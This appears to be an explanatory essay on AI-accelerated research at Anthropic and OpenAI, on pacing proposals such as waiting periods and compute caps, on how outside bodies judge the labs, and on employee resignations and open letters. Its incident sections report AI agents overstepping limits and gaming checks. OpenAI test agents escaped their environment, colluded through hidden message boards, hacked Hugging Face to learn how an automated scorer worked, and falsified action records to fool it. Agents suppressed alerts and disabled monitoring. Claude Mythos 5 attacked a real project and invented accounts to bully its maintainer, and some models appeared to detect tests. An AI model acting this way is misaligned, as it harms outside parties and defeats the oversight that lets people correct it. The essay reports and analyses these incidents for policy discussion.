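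Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the extra code is as good and as concise as earlier code, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. Some of his colleagues disagree. If research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, all else equal, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. But if Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful code has grown only fourfold and output has doubled.

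In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain is very unlikely, because AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

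Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. By October, Anthropic employees were reporting an average twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more useful than its line counts. In one, Claude had to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and scoring were fixed, so this is evidence that Claude is very good at carrying out research tasks that someone else has defined.

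Choosing what to do next is harder for Claude. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude can probably improve on some poor decisions, but these results don't show that it can direct research as well as people do.

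### From twice the progress to ten times the work

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more. Cotra explains this with a simple model in which a lab improves its AI systems partly by using more computing power for training and partly through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. If growth in computing power has not changed, algorithmic progress must account for the whole acceleration.

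Suppose 60 percent of the old rate of progress came from better algorithms and 40 percent from more computing power. If the total doubles from 100 to 200 and computing power still contributes 40, algorithms must contribute 160 instead of 60, or about 2.7 times as much. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the lab's computing power for experiments stays the same, making two to three times as many discoveries requires four to nine times as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months researchers' work may need to be about ten times as fast. Cotra compares this to putting Anthropic's researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every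 day outside.

This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but both numbers are shaky. Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, researchers must have sped up by more than tenfold. The calculation also shows that doubling progress takes about ten times the work, so the limits on the loop are already strong.

Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, which supports the emphasis on algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. If algorithms contributed 80 percent of the old rate of progress instead of 60, they would need to advance only 2.25 times as fast to double the total. That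 would imply a roughly fivefold speed-up in researchers' work, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

An outside estimate also suggests that algorithms are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Kaplan's account is harder to check because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment.

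Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he emphasises that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speedup by now, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But their underestimate is not a reason to assume that progress will keep accelerating, because the remaining ideas keep getting harder and it takes ever more AI assistance just to maintain a doubled pace.

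### Waiting periods

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is built. Under that definition, the natural measure of a brake is how long it delays dangerous capabilities. A brake can slow experiments, the final training run, or AI's contribution to research, and the effects are very different.

A waiting period slows AI's contribution to AI research. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too, as Häggström complains.

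The AI Futures Project put these waits into its forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
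| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. He assumes the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei proposed the wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in steps too small to count.

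Häggström estimates a much longer delay from the 14-day wait, 84 days in total, by counting 14 days for each of six generations. He assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the waits. In the AI Futures Project's model, researchers keep working with the latest AI model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Suppose each new Claude lets Anthropic's researchers work 50 percent faster than the previous one did. During a 14-day wait, they do with the old model what would have taken a little over nine days with the new one. Each wait sets them back less than five days, and six waits set them back 28. If each new model speeds them up by only 20 percent, six waits set them back 14 days. These speed-ups are invented, and the actual model of the delay is more complicated, but it also gives a total of about two to four weeks. The total would come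 close to 84 days only if the researchers could achieve almost nothing with the old model while they waited.

The estimates also refer to different milestones. Häggström counts the days until Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, whereas Lifland's two weeks apply to the earlier point when AI can automate AI research. The fairer comparison is probably the delay to superintelligence, which is 37 days in the model.

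Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. They find that each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and each day of a 60-day wait by about 2.1. Even if the 60-day rate held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months.

Anthropic's promise has benefits beyond the length of the delay. It covers only research on capabilities, so the company's safety researchers could use a new model immediately while their colleagues waited. Evaluators would also have two weeks to look for problems before the model began helping to build its successor. Fourteen days is short for that if one tester is right that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months.

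### Delayed training runs

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Anthropic's other voluntary step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Lifland estimates that this delay, though much longer than a 14-day wait, would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, and he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

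The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. If algorithms improve at the rate Epoch AI found, a training run that starts six weeks later needs about 19 percent less computing power to produce an equally good model. A run that would have lasted 90 days then takes about 73, which recovers 17 of the 42 days lost. During the wait, the lab can also improve its existing models with reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. In the AI Futures Project's model, the wait accounts for most of the delay from Anthropic's two voluntary steps if the company repeats it for every new model.

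Amodei said the training delay was mainly for work on alignment and security. That work may matter more than making the model a few days late, and would matter far more if six weeks of it prevented a theft. Outsiders can't yet tell how much alignment or security has improved.

### Compute caps

A cap on the computing power a lab may use for AI research slows its experiments directly. In Cotra's simple model, halving the computing power for experiments would slow algorithmic progress to about 71 percent of its previous pace, and cutting the computing power to a quarter would halve the pace. A cap would have to remove nine-tenths of the computing power to cancel out a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work.

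A cap on computing power for research would have more effect as AI took over more of the work, because AI systems doing research need chips too. If AI did nearly all the research, halving a lab's computing power would halve the number of both AI researchers and experiments, and progress would fall to half its pace. Anthropic expects the availability of computing power to largely determine the pace of progress under full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan, despite his emphasis on algorithms, calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research even now. This is a good reason to prefer a cap on research to a limit on the size of training runs, which labs can increasingly get around with better methods.

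Better methods would also weaken a research cap over time, because a lab could run the same experiments with less computing power. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a fixed cap would soon allow far more research than regulators intended. The cap would slow that improvement, but regulators would probably still have to tighten the cap.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that slows progress when regulators limit the activities it covers, that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work, and that experts can apply without much argument. They would rather exclude some safety research and product work than count everything an AI company does, which would be simplest. The exclusions would let labs use their remaining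 computing power to make models safer and let the public keep access to the models. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities research.

That rule would sometimes penalise useful safety work. Christiano's work on RLHF, which also went into ChatGPT, shows why they accept that drawback. A company under a cap would have a strong incentive to describe such work as safety research.

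A waiting period is simpler to define, but both rules depend on knowing what a lab does with its own computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track, including how computing power is allocated, and gives the company's own figures. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

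## Whether developers can judge their own conduct

Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power because METR was there by invitation. Labs accused of recklessness usually have this advantage, because they hold the records of what they knew and what precautions they took, and they mostly choose who may read them. The arrangement came under strain in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation and Claude attacked a stranger's software project during a test by a British government institute.

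### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. According to KQED's summary, the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. Within five days, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack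 on Hugging Face.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they believed that an AI scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting it improperly. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to beat. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents wanted the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

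More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. About 7 percent of the records also contained falsified actions, although the ones METR noticed were small experiments. Whenever the agents gave a reason for falsifying a record, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

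### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI had some warning. At the Black Hat security conference in August, it said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. It also told METR that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, almost two weeks before the test began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

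Whether this was recklessness or only negligence depends on whether anyone at OpenAI read the signals and understood them. The company has not published enough to show whether senior staff heard about the message boards in May and carried on anyway.

The case on precautions is stronger. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI deliberately left its usual safeguards off during the test. This was sensible, because developers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it left only the sealed environment and the monitoring to keep the agents off the internet, and both failed. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI took days longer to realise that the attackers had come from its own test. OpenAI says that agents later compromised more of its own systems.

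Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In mid-August the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of its research on hacking and on its forthcoming Astra model. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* adds that OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

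The pause shows that OpenAI was able to stop for two weeks, which makes it harder to argue that competition left it no time to secure the tests beforehand. But pausing is not an admission of earlier recklessness, and courts are generally reluctant to treat repairs after an accident as proof of fault, because that would discourage people from making them. OpenAI's repairs did not prevent another agent from escaping in September, after which it paused training again.

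### What METR was not there to judge

METR's account of the agents' behaviour is good evidence. The investigators read unredacted reasoning, took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI also invited them back twice, with fuller data, after they pointed out gaps.

However, METR had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, nearly all of them about what the agents did and why. The scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, or the earlier message boards. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI had been reckless would want to start with these matters.

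The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted labs to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if labs would not do it voluntarily.

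METR has described a much larger inquiry, in which investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned repairs would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

### Testing with the safeguards off

The other July incident happened during a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

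The institute had left internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. Anyone combining the two could foresee that a model might reach a real target, though it was harder to foresee that Claude would invent people to bully a volunteer. The obvious precaution was to keep the test off the internet. A warning in the instructions would probably not have been enough. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Claude that its target was a real, unrelated person, Claude attacked just as often, although it often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful.

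Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also more often described the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the test, and that part would do little to protect real targets.

This incident complicates the case for taking judgment away from the labs. Anthropic trained the model, but a public institute with no product to sell set the test conditions. Outside testers can be careless too, and a government that wants to judge the labs' precautions will have to meet the same standard when it runs their models.

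Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who work on AI policy at the think tank GovAI, think the problem goes well beyond tests of hacking. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Chan said that models used inside labs may not have had much safety testing, and that labs often have not switched on internal safeguards. He concluded that "we can't trust them completely" to tell the public how safe their models are. He also thought the evaluations labs publish before a release may not reflect how they have been using the model. A customer may read a reassuring report about a model with safeguards after the lab's staff have spent months using it without them.

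Gioino notes that the two men had published a paper the day before about the possibility that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in AI's abilities. Chan is the lead author, and his co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. The paper is about a future risk, so co-authoring it does not mean that Pachocki or Clark endorsed what Chan and Manning said about present practice.

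The labs have confirmed part of the warning. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked three companies during its own tests, while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Chan was more cautious about causes, calling missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in the recent incidents without pointing to a particular one.

Manning overstated one detail when he said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts. METR found that they aimed to alter the record of their actions and showed little interest in altering their reasoning. This matters for supervising such agents because their reasoning was still a useful guide to what they were doing.

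### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit may be the closest thing so far to a public trial over recklessness. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

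The state also says the attack was one of many. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a further allegation that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had reported this itself in October.

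Bonta is suing under two civil laws, so he does not have to prove recklessness in the Model Penal Code's sense and needs only to show that his claims are more likely true than not. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The nonprofits used the same law against five AI companies four days earlier. The second is public nuisance law, which protects rights the whole community shares, such as public health and safety.

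The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, sets out what someone claiming a public nuisance has to prove. Leaving aside a requirement that applies to private plaintiffs and a disputed one about consent, the main points are:

1. The defendant created a harmful condition or allowed it to exist.
2. The condition affected a substantial number of people at the same time.
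3. It would reasonably disturb an ordinary person.
4. The harm is serious enough to outweigh the social usefulness of what the defendant was doing.
5. The defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

California's courts have also said that a defendant must have knowingly created the interference or helped to create it. The fourth point resembles the Code's question about justification. OpenAI could argue that tests like ExploitGym are useful because they reveal what a model can do before customers or criminals find out. The state's best answer is that the same test would have been just as useful in an environment that contained the model.

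Harm may be the hardest element for the state to prove. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing services were unaffected. The incident harmed one company and some of its customers, but it is a small basis for a claim about the public at large. Bonta therefore stresses possible future harm. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the state's fear that rogue agents will interfere with power grids and hospitals.

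California's courts have given this kind of argument some support. They have held that a fire hazard can be a public nuisance, at least in combination with other conditions, and that fear of injury from a dangerous condition can sometimes be enough. But they have also called damage or injury an essential element. The state has to persuade a court that OpenAI's testing is more like a continuing fire hazard than a single fire that is already out.

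The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, since it depends on comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. If OpenAI promised constant oversight but learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim, it would need to explain the discrepancy. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 also looks bad, unless the figures count different things.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has found. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

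OpenAI's reply about other labs does little to defend its precautions, but it is a better answer to the state's allegation that the attack resulted from a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If labs with different cultures had similar incidents, culture explains less than Bonta suggests. OpenAI cannot raise the same objection to the nonprofits' suit, because Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies also cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

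The penalties are small for a frontier lab. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe $400,000 together. If it counted each misled customer instead, the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices, which would probably matter more.

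A verdict would not fully answer whether OpenAI was reckless. Under the jury instruction, a nuisance can be negligent or intentional, and a defendant can sometimes be liable without being negligent. The state could therefore win without proving that anyone consciously disregarded a risk. OpenAI could also win despite having been reckless, if the court found the harm to the public too slight. But a trial might show who saw the warning signs and what they did about them, unless the two sides settle first.

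### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

Most of the other forms of outside judgment depend on the labs' cooperation. In September, for example, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. In the passage Karpf quotes, the evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. Access to training is a real improvement over testing a model shortly before release, because problems may begin during training.

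The commitment is clearer about what evaluators may see than about what they may publish. Anthropic could redact METR's assessment of its research speed, and OpenAI could similarly redact the report on Hugging Face, except for a description of the investigation's scope and terms. Redaction rights let the company being examined control which evidence is published.

The White House accord of 29 September asks for several kinds of checking at once. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

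1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

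This structure is sensible, and large companies already use something like it for their accounts. The first layer covers the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the accord is voluntary and carries no penalty, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

| | What the judge can see | Who learns the result | What happens after a bad result |
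|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Roughly what an employee can see | The public, after redactions, if METR's assessment is a guide | Anthropic decides |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Records that bear on seven agreed questions | The public, after redactions | OpenAI decides |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | A committee of the company's board | The committee should see that someone fixes the problem |
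| California's suit | Whatever subpoenas and the court can obtain | Largely the public, if there is a trial | A judge can impose penalties and order changes |

So far, the outside judges with the least power over developers have seen the most evidence. METR received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI, while the California Attorney General complains that subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI describes its cooperation differently, but a company has an obvious reason to be more open with researchers who cannot fine it. Other states are also seeking information, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August.

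### Whether an industry leader should set the pace

Karpf thinks the labs should not be designing this oversight. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. He points out that Amodei borrowed the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

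Karpf also doubts that evaluators working at a lab can stay independent. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn about $80,000 for similar work, he expects them to end up applying for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If Anthropic's funders pay them as much as its staff earn, they have a different conflict of interest. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

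This worry has some support, since Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. But METR has not behaved like a captured auditor, and it publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's own warning threshold. Its bigger weakness is its lack of power. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

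Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair now than it was in September. In his second essay, Amodei asked for a federal law requiring embedded evaluators, which would partly answer the objection about banking. Karpf could still object to Anthropic's influence over how Congress writes the law. He would rather have existing regulators do more, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

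The main argument for leaving the labs in charge is that outsiders lack the knowledge and access to judge them well. METR's investigation gives this some support. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They could not run the main model involved in the attack. Until their third visit, they misunderstood a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, and they needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the data fitted together. A regulator with less expertise would probably have done worse.

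A law could give regulators access, as it does in banking. Expertise is harder to supply, because governments compete with the labs for the same researchers, and the British incident shows that even a specialist institute can misjudge a test. These are reasons to pay regulators well and train them, but they do not show that the labs judge themselves reliably. Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the experts and all the records and Hugging Face had access to neither.

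## How the dispute has changed conduct inside the labs

Employees have the expertise that regulators often lack, and they see much of what outside investigators have to ask for. But few can stop a training run, so those who think their employer is being reckless have to ask for more time before a release, criticise the lab in public, sign letters with colleagues at rival labs, or resign.

### Three resignations

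Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's Superalignment team until both resigned in May 2024. The team was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into security, monitoring and alignment for its next models.

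OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. At the end of May the board set up a safety and security committee, and Altman sat on it until September. Leike's resignation may have helped bring about the committee, but it did not get his former colleagues the resources he had asked for. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power.

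Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes his farewell letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises at once. He wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he gave no examples and asked for no particular change, so the company could easily ignore the warning. Anthropic did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment, and later that month it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the unconditional promise to pause.

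David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps and fixing problems as they appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

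This is a serious objection to Altman's case for gradual release, which depends on developers making mistakes while the mistakes are small. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have to do to satisfy him.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

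Days after Leike left, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, had refused, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

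Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees it would not hold most of them to it.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

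1. Companies will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding equity.
2. They will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They will let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against someone who discloses confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

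In a statement posted in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a discussion thread, Anthropic said that it had never tied equity to silence, but had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. It had been removing these terms since 1 June, three days before the open letter and about two weeks after the Vox report, and promised not to enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Given that timing, embarrassment at OpenAI probably did more than the letter to bring about the change.

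California has since turned part of the fourth request into law. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, AI developers may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so it might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also does not protect someone who posts a warning publicly on X.

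### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Two years after the "Right to Warn", a far larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a much gentler letter that appeared on 28 July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text. The letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, and there is a real risk that people will lose the ability to understand or control the results.

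The second paragraph says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models.

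The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist. Sutskever, who by then had his own company, also signed, as did Leike, who had moved to Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. No xAI staff signed.

| Company | Signatures in an early count | Share of staff |
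|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz quotes these shares from Andrew Trask. They are based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

The signatories did not mention extinction, ask any company to slow down, name a capability level at which one should, or propose a law. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Individual signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no one was willing to stop alone, so people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would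 be negligent not to have a plan for one.

Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement with its benefits for commuters. He also thought talk of security measures made the problem sound more ordinary than it is. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft but defended the letter's ambiguity, because it let people with different views of the danger sign the same request.

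Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement, the June report by Favaro and Clark, pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Both statements are consistent with the companies' earlier statements, but there were also other reasons to sign.

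A government-backed system could hold every lab to the same rules, so neither company would have to fall behind the other. It might also give them the legal protection that Amodei later said coordination would need. The government was already interfering with releases in ways that were hard to predict. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the letter.

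Endorsing the letter carried little risk for the companies, because it asked the government to act and committed them to nothing. The "Right to Warn" had demanded concessions from the employers of its thirteen signatories, which helps to explain why some signatories stayed anonymous while Anthropic's chief executive signed the later letter himself. OpenAI also signed an open letter that Microsoft had organised to defend models whose weights anyone can download. The two positions are compatible, but pacing development becomes harder once a powerful model is available to everyone.

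### The response to Coxon's resignation

Six weeks after the letter, Coxon accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's post within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more receptive by then, partly because of growing opposition to data centres. He also warns that beliefs can spread simply because people keep hearing them, so the size of the audience does not show that Coxon was right.

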